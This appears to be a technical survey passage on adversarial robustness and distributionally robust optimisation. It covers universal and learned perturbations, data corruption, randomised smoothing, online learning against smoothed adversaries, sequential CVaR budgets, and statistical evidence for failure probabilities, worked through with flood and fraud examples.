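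The identity requires a class of rules that *Foundations of Multistage Stochastic Programming* (2021) calls decomposable, meaning that if two rules are allowed, so is any rule that uses one of them on some inputs and the other on the rest. A limit on the change to each image has this property, but a limit on the average change does not. In the earlier example of ten points with a total movement of 1, one allowed rule uses all the movement on the three nearest points and another uses it all on a fourth. Combining them would require a total movement of 2, so the adversary has to decide where movement does the most damage. Replacing the limit with a penalty on movement, as Sinha and colleagues do, lets the adversary treat each input separately again. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) proves that, with squared Wasserstein distance in the adversary's objective, the resulting rule is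 well defined and attains the maximum.

When there are infinitely many inputs, the worst loss may be too irregular a function of the input to have an expectation (*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, 2019). *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) compares definitions that avoid this problem, for instance by allowing only sufficiently regular rules, and studies when they agree. *Policy Transforms and Learning Optimal Policies* (2020) and *Interchange Rules for Integral Functions* (2023) give general conditions for the exchange. An engineer can ignore the matter if the loss is continuous and Δ is closed and bounded.

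The worst rule also depends on the model. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) describes the attack as a map that depends on the classifier, so each classifier has its own shifted distribution of images. If a developer tests a new classifier on altered images saved from an attack on the old one, the adversary chose those alterations before the new classifier existed, so a good score doesn't rule out a successful new attack.

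### One perturbation for every input

Some adversaries cannot react to the input. Someone who prints a sticker for a road sign has to choose the design before knowing the next car's distance and angle, or the lighting. A single δ used for every X is called a universal perturbation, and the quantity to control is then sup over δ of E[ℓ(θ, X, δ)]. The adversary can't find this perturbation one input at a time, because a rule that uses one δ for some inputs and a different δ for others is not constant.

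The two Gaussian classes used earlier to compare random and chosen perturbations show how much this restriction can matter. The classes are equally common, each centre is at distance 2 from a flat boundary, and perturbations have length at most 1.

| What the adversary can do | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3% |
| Add random noise of length 1, in 3,072 dimensions | 2.3% |
| Choose one perturbation for all inputs | 8.0% |
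| Choose one perturbation for each label | 15.9% |
| Choose one perturbation for each input | 15.9% |

A universal perturbation that pushes one class towards the boundary pushes the other class away from it. An adversary who knows the label can use two opposite perturbations to push both classes towards the boundary. Seeing the input too doesn't help the adversary here, since the boundary lies in the same direction from every point in a class. Deep networks have curved boundaries, so the best direction can differ from image to image.

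### A search for the worst distribution

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (ICML 2026) tests noise distributions that use different amounts of information about the image. For cases where the perturbation distribution is unknown, Wang and colleagues define a score as the lowest probability of a correct label under any distribution in an admissible set. They prove that, averaged over images, this score is at least the adversarial robustness (the share of images whose label no allowed perturbation can change) and at most the probabilistic robustness under any one distribution in the set. It equals adversarial robustness if the set is unrestricted. They also prove that letting the distribution depend on the input cannot raise the score, because distributions that ignore the input are still allowed.

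To estimate the score, Wang and colleagues hold the classifier fixed and train a mixture of Gaussian distributions to produce damaging noise. The mixture generates a small pattern, which interpolation enlarges to the image's size, and a squashing function keeps the change to each pixel within the budget. Over 50 passes through the training images, they adjust the mixture to shrink the gap between the classifier's score for the right label and its highest score for a wrong one. They then apply fresh noise from the mixture to test images that the classifier had labelled correctly. In different versions, the mixture ignores the image or depends on its label, on features extracted from it, or on both.

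The table gives the percentage of those CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet18 network still labelled correctly, using a mixture of seven Gaussians. The budget is the largest change allowed to any pixel.

| Perturbation | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.71 | 99.30 | 97.26 |
| Learned, independent of the image | 97.51 | 91.10 | 73.25 |
| Learned, dependent on the label | 95.57 | 86.51 | 64.88 |
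| Learned, dependent on the input | 98.67 | 95.01 | 84.17 |
| Learned, dependent on both | 96.77 | 90.98 | 76.27 |
| PGD attack, 10 steps | 34.91 | 6.33 | 0.05 |

At the largest budget, noise that did not depend on the image raised the error rate from 2.7% to 26.8%. Noise with a particular pattern can be about ten times as harmful as uniform noise, so a test with uniform noise can miss most of the risk even when nobody tailors perturbations to each image.

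However, the learned scores are in the wrong order. The score under the worst input-dependent distribution must be no higher than under the worst independent one, but it is 84.17%, compared with 73.25%. The score under the worst distribution that depends on both label and input should be no higher than under the worst label-dependent one, but it is 76.27%, compared with 64.88%. Both reversals also occur at the smaller budgets and in all four configurations of a separate test that varied the mixture's design. These results do not fit the paper's conclusion that stronger dependence consistently lowers the score.

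The search must therefore have missed more damaging distributions. It may have stalled in training, or it may have found noise that worked better on the training images than on the test images. The classifier labelled all the scored images correctly, so its features reveal the label, and an input-dependent distribution could have copied the label-dependent one. The input-dependent search therefore fell short by at least 19 percentage points. The score also varied with the network that supplied the features, ranging from 76.27% to 86.41% for the same ResNet18 classifier when the noise depended on both label and input.

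An incomplete search for a minimum gives an upper bound on that minimum, so the score is an upper bound on robustness, although Wang and colleagues offer it as a conservative lower bound. The figure of 64.88% is evidence that label-dependent noise can reduce accuracy to about 65%, but worse label-dependent noise may exist. If input-dependent distributions are allowed to concentrate on one perturbation per image, the PGD result shows that their true minimum is at most 0.05%. In that case, the higher scores in the table reflect the limits of the mixture and the search. These scores are useful as a stress test harsher than uniform noise, but they don't guarantee robustness.

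### Altering the data before or after the draw

Training data can be a covariate as well. An adversary may alter the distribution before the data are drawn, or see the data and then alter them. Suppose a statistician uses 100 tosses of a fair coin to estimate the chance of heads, and an adversary wants the estimate to be as wrong as possible. An adversary who acts before the tosses can change the probability of heads by 0.05, for example to 0.55. The number of heads then differs from 50 by 5.8 on average. An adversary who acts after the tosses can change five of the recorded results to whichever side is ahead. The average difference is then 9.0, which is larger because chance sometimes offsets the bias introduced by the first adversary.

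With 10,000 tosses and the same 5% limit, the two errors are 5.0 and 5.4 percentage points, so the order hardly matters. It can matter much more for rare events. In the earlier flood example, 37% of 200-year records contain no breach. An adversary who replaces a random 1% of the entries without seeing them barely changes that figure. An adversary who sees the record and can rewrite any two entries can remove every breach from 92% of such records. Acting before the draw is just as harmful if the adversary can target breaches, because removing them from P takes a total variation of only 0.005.

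In *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, Bennouna and Van Parys (2022) distinguish three reasons why a decision based on data can perform worse than expected. Statistical error comes from random sampling and shrinks as the sample grows. Bounded noise may affect every data point, and corruption may replace a fraction of the points. Collecting more data from the same source removes neither the noise nor the corruption.

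To guard against noise, they replace the loss at each data point with the largest loss within the noise bound, as adversarial training does. To guard against corruption, they calculate the largest average loss that changing any fraction α of the points could produce. If the town's records match P, the sluice gates are left out and α is 0.05, the result is 7.05, the same as for the total variation ball of radius 0.05. The calculation covers every choice of points to change, so it protects the town even from someone who saw the whole record before altering it.

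A designer who expects random corruption needs to allow for more than the average number of corrupt records. If each of 200 records has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, the average is two, but there are more than two 32% of the time. Allowing for five covers 98% of cases.

A method that protects against one of the three problems may fail against another. Bennouna and Van Parys point out that the likelihood set, which handles statistical error efficiently, can severely underestimate losses when the data are noisy. They combine it with a Lévy–Prokhorov ball, and in tests on real stock data the combination gave a better balance of risk and return than the benchmarks.

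### When the decision-maker sees the covariate

Seeing the covariate helps a decision-maker for the same reason that it helps an adversary. Suppose heavy snow falls in one winter in ten. A flood follows 11% of these winters and 1% of the others, for an overall rate of 2%. Each spring the town can spend 1 on temporary barriers that prevent a flood loss of 20. If it ignores the snow, its best policy is never to put them up, which costs 0.4 a year on average. Putting them up only after heavy snow reduces the average cost to 0.28.

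Poursoltani, Delage and Georghiou (2023), in *Robust Data-driven Prescriptiveness Optimization*, describe this kind of problem as contextual stochastic optimisation. Contextual DRO adds an ambiguity set 𝒬. For an observed context x, the decision-maker solves

min over θ of sup over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(θ, δ) | X = x]

The conditional distribution is hard to estimate because only records from similar contexts provide direct evidence about it. A 200-year record contains about 20 winters with heavy snow. The standard error of the estimated flood rate is about 1 percentage point for all winters together but 7 points for these 20. There is a 10% chance that none of the 20 led to a flood, in which case barriers would look like a waste of money. Adding more covariates quickly makes this worse. Ten yes-or-no covariates define 1,024 contexts, so most would not appear in the record.

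Statisticians therefore borrow evidence from other contexts, for example with a random forest or a kernel estimate, both of which give more weight to records from similar conditions. This reduces the random error but adds a second error if the contexts differ in ways that matter. An ambiguity set can allow for both errors, but its radius must suit the amount of relevant data. With the chi-squared divergence, the radius that gave a 95% upper limit earlier was 2.71/N. For heavy-snow winters N is 20 instead of 200, so the radius is ten times as large. If the estimated flood rate is 11%, the worst-case rate is about 22%. A context with few records can therefore lead to a more cautious decision even if it is no more dangerous than the others.

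Poursoltani and colleagues use a set that leaves the covariate's distribution fixed and allows each conditional probability to grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − α). The worst-case expected loss is then the CVaR within each context, averaged over contexts. With a factor of 2, the worst-case cost of putting up barriers only after heavy snow is 0.46. If the factor of 2 applied to the joint distribution of snow and floods, the cost would be 0.56, because the adversary could also make heavy snow more common. The first set suits a town that trusts its snow statistics but not its estimates of the chance of flooding given the snow. It gives no protection against a climate shift that brings more snow.

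They also maximise the lowest value, over the ambiguity set, of the coefficient of prescriptiveness, which measures how much a policy gains from the covariate. The coefficient is 0 for a policy that only matches the best fixed decision in the data and 1 for one that matches perfect foresight. Perfect foresight would cost the town 0.02 a year, so the policy based on snow scores (0.40 − 0.28)/(0.40 − 0.02), or 0.32.

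If the objective is an ordinary expected loss, the town can plan for each context separately, by the same exchange that lets an adversary treat each input separately. *Risk-averse Decision Making with Contextual Information* (2025) restates that principle for decisions of this kind. The CVaR of the loss over all winters is harder to split by context, because the worst 5% of outcomes can come from several contexts. But once the reserve t in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula is fixed, the town can again plan for each context separately, so it only has to search for a single reserve shared by all contexts.

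### When the decision-maker tosses the coin

A decision-maker can also create a covariate and keep it hidden from the adversary. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*, use a version of Ellsberg's urn, with red and blue balls in unknown proportion. A player names a colour and draws a ball, losing $1 if the colours match and winning $1 if they don't. Whichever colour the player names, the worst urn contains only that colour, so the worst-case expected reward is −$1. If the player names red with probability p, the worst-case expected reward is

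−2 × |p − 1/2|

Tossing a fair coin makes this zero. The worst urn can depend on p but not on how the coin lands, so no mixture of balls gives the player an expected loss.

The benefit comes from not knowing the distribution. Delage and colleagues prove that when P is known, choosing randomly between decisions cannot improve on the best single decision if risk is measured by expected loss, VaR, CVaR or entropic risk. Randomising can even increase CVaR. Suppose one decision always loses 1, and another loses 2 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. Each has a CVaR of 1 at the 0.5 level, but choosing between them with a coin toss gives 1.25.

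Under some other risk measures, randomising can lower risk even when the distribution is known. In one example, a manager has to pick one of five projects and measures risk as a penalty on below-average returns minus the average return. The best single project has a risk of −0.53. Choosing project 1 with probability 81% and project 4 with probability 19% lowers the risk to −0.69, even though each of these projects on its own has a risk above −0.53.

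The benefit of randomising is larger when the probabilities in the same example are uncertain and the manager maximises the worst-case expected return. The best single project guarantees an expected return of $0.50 million, and a random choice among three projects guarantees $1.48 million. Delage and colleagues prove that for any ambiguity-averse measure satisfying mild conditions, some problem exists in which a random decision beats every fixed one. Their proof uses an urn with K colours, where a player who picks a colour at random loses with probability 1/K, whatever the urn contains. The essential supremum does not meet the conditions, because a loss is still possible however large K is. Randomising therefore helps against a worst-case distribution only if the decision-maker is willing to average over the outcomes of their own randomisation.

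The options also have to be indivisible. A player who could stake 50 cents on each colour would break even for certain and would not need a coin. More generally, randomising doesn't help if the risk measure is convex and the decision-maker can choose any blend of the options, as the lender could when dividing money between two borrowers.

The coin must be tossed after the adversary moves. If someone fills the urn after seeing the toss, the player loses $1 again. Security services use random patrols on the same principle. An attacker may know how likely each route is but must not learn today's route. The decision-maker may also be tempted to change course after the draw. If the manager draws project 4, the risk is 1.13, and switching to project 2 would lower it to −0.53. Delage and colleagues suggest preventing this by, for example, having a third party carry out the choice or agreeing to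 pay a penalty for departing from it.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing applies the same idea to classifiers. The designer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. If the classifier gives the right label to a fraction p of noisy copies, with p above one half, no perturbation shorter than

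σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority label. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this radius is 1.16.

As Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, explain, the certificate published by Cohen and colleagues in 2019 relies on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the most powerful statistical test. Suppose an attacker moves the input by a distance a. Among all classifiers that are right on a fraction p of the original noisy copies, the one that suffers most has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. For that classifier the fraction falls to

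Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − a/σ)

In the example, this is 91% after a move of 0.5 and 63% after a move of 1, and it reaches one half at 1.16. The radius has the same form as Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to a linear classifier's nearest error. For a deep network their formula was only a prediction, but the radius is a guarantee for the majority label, whatever the shape of the network's boundary.

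This worst-case guarantee comes from a probability distribution, but the usual objection to such distributions does not apply because the designer generates the noise and therefore knows P exactly. However, the classifier has to work on noisy inputs. If doubling σ to 1 reduces p from 0.99 to 0.80, the radius falls to 0.84.

Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, put the order of moves into a single formula:

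E over inputs of { max over u in U(x) of P(wrong label when z comes from u) }

An input x arrives at random, and the adversary picks a distribution u from a set U(x) before the noise produces the final input z. This loss is connected to smoothing through total variation. If an attacker moves an image by a small distance, the noise around the new image has nearly the same distribution as the noise around the old one, so the error rate cannot change much. This argument is simple but gives a weaker guarantee than the Neyman–Pearson lemma. In the example, it guarantees a majority only up to a distance of 0.66, compared with 1.16 from the lemma.

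For a model that predicts a number, the designer can return the average prediction over noisy copies. Zhang and Frank prove that this average moves by less than ε for any perturbation shorter than

σ × √(log(1 + ε²/C))

where C is an upper limit on the variance of the predictions under the noise. Suppose the model predicts an angle, its noisy predictions have a standard deviation of 5 degrees and the designer can tolerate a change of 10 degrees. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.63. Knowing how steeply the average changes near the input can increase this. If it is flat there, the radius becomes 0.70. On a task of predicting the rotation of handwritten digits, adding this information gave significantly larger radii than an earlier smoothing method.

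The classification guarantee applies to the label with the highest exact probability, and it holds even if the attacker knows σ and every detail of the network. In practice, the designer estimates that label from a limited number of noisy copies of the input, and must draw the noise after the attacker has fixed the input. If the attacker can predict the draws, for instance because the software reuses the same random seed, they can look for an input on which most of those copies are misclassified. Ahmadi and colleagues describe a general way to turn a randomised classifier into a deterministic one while preserving its robustness, which leaves no draws to predict.

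## Limiting an adversary who acts many times

A fraudster who has found a gap in a bank's filter can look for another after the bank closes it. The earlier formula for n tries does not apply here, because it assumes blind tries against a system that never changes. Online learning, the study of predictions made one after another, treats this contest as a repeated game, and its results show which limits on an adversary allow a learner to keep up.

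### A game with many rounds

Suppose the bank blocks every payment above a limit θ. In each round, the bank sets θ, the fraudster chooses an amount and whether the payment is fraudulent, and the bank then finds out whether it was right. After T rounds, the bank's regret is

(mistakes the bank made) − (mistakes the best single limit would have made)

A class of rules is learnable if some strategy makes regret grow more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round shrinks to zero. A strategy can have low regret and still make many mistakes. If coin tosses decide which payments are fraudulent, every limit is wrong about half the time, so a bank that is also wrong about half the time can have almost no regret.

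The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Payment limits have VC dimension 1 because a single payment can fall on either side of a limit, but no limit blocks the smaller of two payments and allows the larger.

The Littlestone dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of rounds for which an adversary, choosing each point based on the labels of earlier points, can ensure that either label still fits some rule in the class. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025) note in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* that the class of rules that each flag at most k inputs has Littlestone dimension k.

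For payment limits, the Littlestone dimension is infinite if an amount can be any real number. The fraudster starts with a payment in the middle of the range and chooses the label that makes the bank's answer wrong, which leaves half the range for the true limit. The fraudster then repeats this in the middle of the remaining half. Some limit always fits every label so far, so the best limit makes no mistakes while the bank is wrong every time. If the bank chooses its limit at random, the fraudster can toss a coin for each label and still cause T/2 mistakes on average over T payments.

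Learning from random data is far easier than learning against an adversary. Suppose 1,000 payment amounts are drawn uniformly at random, and those above a fixed limit are fraudulent. A bank that sets θ halfway between the largest honest payment and the smallest fraudulent one so far makes only about four mistakes. In general, a class is learnable from random data if its VC dimension is finite, but learning against an unrestricted adversary requires a finite Littlestone dimension.

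Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020), in *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*, trace the difference to precision, because the adversary needs ever finer control as the remaining range shrinks. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2018), in *Online Learning*, consider infinite precision an unreasonable assumption about a real opponent. They prove that if uniform noise of width γ blurs each choice, a learner can keep its regret on thresholds to at most

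2 + √(2T × (4 ln T + ln(1/γ)))

For 1,000 rounds, this is 256 when the noise covers 1% of the range and 313 when it covers a billionth of it. An unrestricted adversary can cause a regret of 500.

### The smoothed adversary

In each round, a smoothed adversary chooses a distribution instead of a point, and the input is drawn at random from that distribution. The adversary may react to everything that has happened so far and can label the input freely. The distribution's density ratio to a fixed base measure, often the uniform distribution, can be at most 1/σ. This is the same cap as in CVaR, with ρ = σ. If the rule and the labels are fixed, the largest expected loss the adversary can cause in one round is therefore the CVaR of the loss under the base measure.

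At σ = 0.05, the fraudster has to spread each payment over at least 5% of the range. Once the bank has narrowed the true limit to an interval covering 0.1% of the range, each payment has at most a 0.001/0.05, or 2%, chance of landing in that interval.

Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, prove that some algorithm can learn any class of finite VC dimension d against such an adversary. Apart from constants and smaller logarithmic factors, its regret is at most

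√(dT × ln(T/(dσ))) + d × ln(T/(dσ))

They also show that for every d and σ with dσ ≤ 1, there is a class on which every algorithm has a regret of at least a constant times

√(dT × ln(1/(dσ)))

The lower bound depends only weakly on σ. With d = 1, reducing σ from 0.01 to 0.000001 lets the adversary concentrate its choices 10,000 times as much but raises the bound by only 73%.

To prove the lower bound, Haghtalab and colleagues divide the range into 1/σ equal intervals. A uniform distribution over one interval satisfies the cap, so the adversary can pick any interval and run a binary search over them without reacting to the learner. If σ is 1/1,024, it can halve the range ten times. In a game of 1,000 rounds, it can spend 100 rounds on each step and label every payment by a coin toss. The bank gets about 50 of each 100 wrong. The best limit in hindsight agrees with the majority at every step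 and gets about 46 wrong per 100, so the total regret over the ten steps is about 40. For larger d, the construction uses d separate ranges, each with its own threshold.

The upper bound is harder to prove when the adversary reacts to earlier draws, because the usual statistical theory needs the draws to be independent. Haghtalab and colleagues solve this with a coupling, which generates two random processes together so that they can be compared. Suppose the adversary wants a uniform draw from a set S that fills a fraction σ of the range. (Any distribution within the cap is a mixture of uniform draws from sets at least this large.) The coupling draws k points uniformly from the whole range and picks one at random from those that land in S. If all k points miss S, which happens with probability (1 − σ)^k, it makes a separate draw from S. The result is uniform on S in either case.

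With σ = 0.05 and 1,000 rounds, k = 225 is enough to ensure, with probability at least 99%, that all 1,000 of the fraudster's payments are among 225,000 independent uniform points. These points exist only in the proof, but they limit how many payments the fraudster can crowd into any small interval.

Crowding matters because the bank can consider only finitely many limits. Suppose it uses a grid of 100,000. Any other limit leads to different decisions from the nearest grid limit only within an interval covering at most 1/100,000 of the range. The busiest such interval contains about 11 of the uniform points, so using the grid adds at most about 11 mistakes. A standard method called Hedge, which gives less weight to limits that have led to more mistakes, has a regret of at most √((T/2) × ln N) against the best of N limits, or 76 here. Adding 10 for the 1% chance that the coupling fails gives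 a total of about 97, compared with 500 for an unrestricted adversary.

### Other limits that make learning possible

A density cap is only one way to restrict the adversary. Blanchard and Kpotufe ask which families of allowed distributions make a class learnable. For an adversary who fixes every distribution in advance, and a class with finite VC dimension, their answer resembles the Littlestone dimension, except that each step is a region where two rules disagree. A step counts only if some allowed distribution gives its region a probability of at least ε. The class is learnable exactly when the number of these steps is limited for every ε above zero. Learning is therefore possible only if a fraudster cannot keep putting probability ε into ever smaller intervals.

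The condition for learning against an adversary who reacts is more complicated, and some simple classes can be learned against an adversary who plans in advance but not against one who reacts. For linear classifiers the two conditions are the same, though the speed of learning may differ.

One of the families they study allows heavier tails than a density cap does. An event with probability p under the base measure may have probability up to f(p), where f(p) goes to zero as p does. In the earlier example of exponential losses, the true distribution broke every density cap but satisfies this weaker limit with f(p) = √p. Classes with finite VC dimension remain learnable under this limit.

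The bank could use an evenly spaced grid because it knew the base measure was uniform. Until recently, every successful algorithm for smoothed adversaries needed some knowledge of this kind. Blanchard and Kpotufe show that for linear and polynomial classifiers, one learner can succeed against every learnable family without knowing which family it faces. It is not known whether such a learner exists for every class, and their general procedures are not computationally efficient.

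*Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) leaves the adversary unrestricted and instead compares the learner with a weaker benchmark. The benchmark is the adversarial loss of the best fixed rule, which counts a mistake if any point within distance γ of the input would get the wrong label. The learner's loss counts only its actual mistakes. If γ is 1% of the range, binary search stops helping the adversary after six halvings, because every remaining limit is within γ of the next payment and the benchmark counts a mistake too. The paper's bound on regret over 1,000 rounds is then about 70.

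They prove a similar bound when the benchmark requires a rule to be right on slightly more than half of the noisy copies of each input. Both bounds depend on the VC dimension and on the number of small balls needed to cover the input space. The logarithm of that number grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions. Montasser and colleagues show that this dependence is unavoidable for some classes, though better bounds hold for linear classifiers.

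The inputs can also be random while an adversary chooses the labels. For example, emails might arrive at random while some of the people who report them as spam are lying. Rakhlin and colleagues prove that regret then depends on the class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its rules can fit random labels on random inputs. A finite VC dimension is therefore enough for learning, however the adversary labels the inputs. But if an adversary chooses the inputs, the harder worst-case measure applies even when the labels are coin tosses.

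*Decision Making in Changing Environments* (Chen and Rakhlin, 2025) describes a more general setting that mixes chance with adversarial choice. Before the game, the environment picks a set of models from a collection known to the learner, without revealing which one. In each round it can use any model in that set. The data are ordinary random data if the set contains one model, and the adversary is unrestricted if it contains every model. Other sets give intermediate cases, for example an adversary who can corrupt each observation with probability β.

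The upper and lower bounds on the learner's error use the same measure of difficulty, but evaluate it at precisions that differ by a factor that depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate sets. The lower bound holds even for environments that never change, while the upper bound covers environments that react to the learner. Much of the difficulty can therefore come from not knowing the environment, even if it never reacts.

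### Ignoring rare perturbations can reduce the data needed

Limiting an adversary can also save training data, as mentioned earlier. Proposition 4.2 in Robey and colleagues' paper gives the size of the saving for specially constructed classes of rules. For any threshold ρ₀ between 0 and 1/2, there is a class of rules for which estimating the lowest achievable loss to within ε takes a number of examples proportional to

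log₂(1/ρ₀)/ε² when ρ = 0, and 1/ε² when ρ is between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀

With ρ₀ = 0.01, the proof places eight inputs far enough apart that their perturbation sets do not overlap. Each of the 256 rules has its own eight-digit binary code and gives the label 1 everywhere except in tiny regions near the inputs whose digits are 1. These regions have a total probability of at most ρ₀. At ρ = 0, any such region counts as a failure, so the rules produce every possible pattern of failures on the eight inputs. At ρ = 0.01, the regions are too small to count as failures.

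The higher tolerance does reduce the number of examples needed, but it also gives every rule in the class the same loss on every example, so the learner has no reason to prefer one rule over another. The class also changes with ρ₀. Robey and colleagues say the number of examples can be exponentially smaller, but the ratio grows only with the logarithm of 1/ρ₀. When ρ₀ is one in a million, the ratio is about 20, ignoring constants.

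### One budget for a whole sequence

In the games so far, the adversary could use the full cap in every round. Some sequential problems call for a limit on the total. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, study Markov decision processes, in which a system moves between states with probabilities that depend on its current state and the action taken. An adversary multiplies the probability of each move by a factor w_t. Chow and colleagues prove that

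CVaR_α(total cost) = the largest expected total cost when w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T ≤ 1/(1 − α) on every path

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its moves, so the product of the factors is the density ratio for the whole path. The budget is therefore the usual CVaR cap applied to paths.

Suppose a town floods with probability 0.1 each year, independently, and each flood costs 10. At α = 0.9 the budget is 10. Over two years, the probability of two floods is 0.01 and the probability of exactly one is 0.18. The worst 10% of outcomes contains all of the two-flood case and half of the one-flood case, so the CVaR of the total cost is (0.01 × 20 + 0.09 × 10)/0.1 = 11.

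The adversary can reach this figure by making a flood certain in the first year, which multiplies its probability by 10 and uses up the budget. If the adversary gets a fresh budget of 10 in the second year, it can make a flood certain in that year too.

| Adversary | Flood in year 1 | Flood in year 2 | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 2 |
| One budget of 10 for both years | 100% | 10% | 11 |
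| A fresh budget of 10 each year | 100% | 100% | 20 |

The expected cost over ten years is 10 without an adversary. It rises to 28.5 if the adversary has a single budget of 10 for the whole period, and to 100 if it gets a fresh budget each year. Chow and colleagues call the fresh-budget version very conservative because the worst can happen at every step.

In *ACREL*, Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) apply the budget to a learned adversary. After each move, they divide the remaining budget by the factor the adversary applied to the probability of the state that was reached. The adversary's budget therefore grows if it makes an outcome less likely and that outcome still happens. As in the single-step game for CVaR, the adversary can only reweight outcomes that are already possible. In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) use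 the same equivalence to generate difficult paths for training simulated robots.

A decision-maker who minimises the CVaR of the total cost must also track how much of the adversary's budget remains. After a flood in the first year, the town can regard itself as already in the worst tenth of outcomes, so it should plan the second year by expected cost. If it applied CVaR at 0.9 again, it would be preparing for an adversary with a fresh budget. Chow and colleagues therefore include the remaining tolerated fraction in the state. This makes the problem tractable, and they tested their algorithm on grids with thousands of states.

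### When a limit describes a real adversary

Limiting the adversary's precision is justified if something outside their control blurs each choice. Camera noise does this when the adversary puts a sticker on a road sign, but an adversary who uploads an image file can set every pixel exactly. The designer can create the limit by adding noise after the adversary has chosen an input, as in randomised smoothing.

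Rounding also limits the fraudster's precision. Payments of up to €10,000 in whole cents take a million values, so every distribution over them satisfies the cap with σ equal to one in a million. The fraudster can halve this range only about 20 times. The same argument doesn't help for images made of 3,072 numbers that each take 256 values, because ln(1/σ) is then about 17,000. For a linear classifier on these images, which has a VC dimension of 3,073, the general regret bound is uninformative for at least the first 52 million rounds, ignoring constants.

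A density cap also misdescribes an adversary who fully controls a small share of the inputs. If amounts can take any value, a fraudster who supplies 1% of payments and chooses their exact amounts violates every cap relative to the uniform distribution, even if the other 99% are random. Chen and Rakhlin's model of corruption with probability β fits this case better.

A budget for the whole sequence suits errors that are unlikely to happen at every step, but it can be too small when the same error repeats. If the true chance of a flood is 0.2 a year instead of 0.1, the expected cost over ten years is 20, which the CVaR at 0.9, 28.5, covers. Over 100 years, the expected cost is 200, but the CVaR is only about 150. The allowance above the mean grows roughly with the square root of the number of years, while the effect of the error grows in proportion to it. Allowing the adversary a new factor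 of 2 each year, enough to raise that year's chance from 0.1 to 0.2, would cover the error over any period.

Records of past inputs can show that a density cap is too strict. If a region chosen in advance has a base probability of 0.1% but receives 10% of the inputs over a long period, σ can be no larger than about 0.01. Records that fit the cap are weaker evidence that it holds, because an adversary may not yet have had a reason to concentrate its choices in one region.

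## Estimating each measure from samples, searches and proofs

The flood-wall example had few enough outcomes to list them all with their probabilities. Nobody can list every perturbation that a real system might face, so its developers have to work from partial evidence. They can draw perturbations at random from P, search for damaging ones, or try to prove that no perturbation in Δ raises the loss above some level.

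### What each kind of evidence bounds

Suppose a tester draws 299 perturbations independently from P, and the largest loss among them is 7. The supremum of the loss over Δ is then at least 7, but it could be far higher. With 95% confidence, 7 is an upper bound on VaR at the 0.99 level. If that VaR were above 7, each draw would have more than a 1% chance of producing a loss above 7, and the chance that none of the 299 did so would be below 0.99^299, which is just under 5%.

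A search usually finds larger losses than random draws, so it gives a tighter lower bound on the supremum. But because the search favours damaging perturbations, the share that cause failures does not estimate the failure probability under P. An upper bound on the supremum requires a proof that covers all of Δ.

| Evidence | Worst-case loss | Failure probability under P |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from P | Lower bound | An interval, at a chosen confidence |
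| Search for damaging perturbations | Lower bound, usually a higher one | No estimate |
| Proof covering all of Δ | Upper bound | Zero, if the proof rules out every failure |

The bounds reverse direction when researchers report accuracy instead of loss. Mu and Lim (2025) explain in *Get Global Guarantees* that accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the share of inputs that no allowed perturbation can break, and the share that a developer can certify is a lower bound. They add that the two bounds are often far apart. Checking every perturbation is infeasible, since even a small greyscale image of a digit can have over 10^200 allowed perturbations.

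Part of this gap comes from proofs that use loose bounds. Verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, often save time by bounding each unit of a network separately. Suppose perturbations can move s anywhere between −1 and 1, and two units output max(s + 0.5, 0) and max(s, 0). The first output is never smaller than the second. Separate bounds show only that the first is at least 0 and the second is at most 1, so the verifier has to allow for the first minus the second being as low as −1. It may then fail to certify a robust network.

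Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built networks from pairs of units like these and in several other ways, so that they could prove the right answer by hand. Ordinary benchmarks lack known answers. The annual verification competition uses a majority vote when numerical tolerances make verifiers disagree, and it counts a network as robust if no verifier finds a valid counterexample. The new tests exposed several problems with numerical tolerances and a programming bug in popular verifiers, so a certificate from a verifier may still be wrong.

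### How many draws a probability needs

If n independent draws produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability p is about 3/n. Showing that p is below one in a million at this confidence level therefore requires about three million draws without a failure. If the test plan allows one failure, it requires 4.7 million draws.

A system has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. Three million draws contain no failures only 5% of the time if p is exactly one in a million, compared with 74% of the time if p is one in ten million.

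Measuring p takes more draws than bounding it. With n draws, the relative standard error is about 1/√(np), so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures. When p is 10^-9, this means about 10^11 draws, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026).

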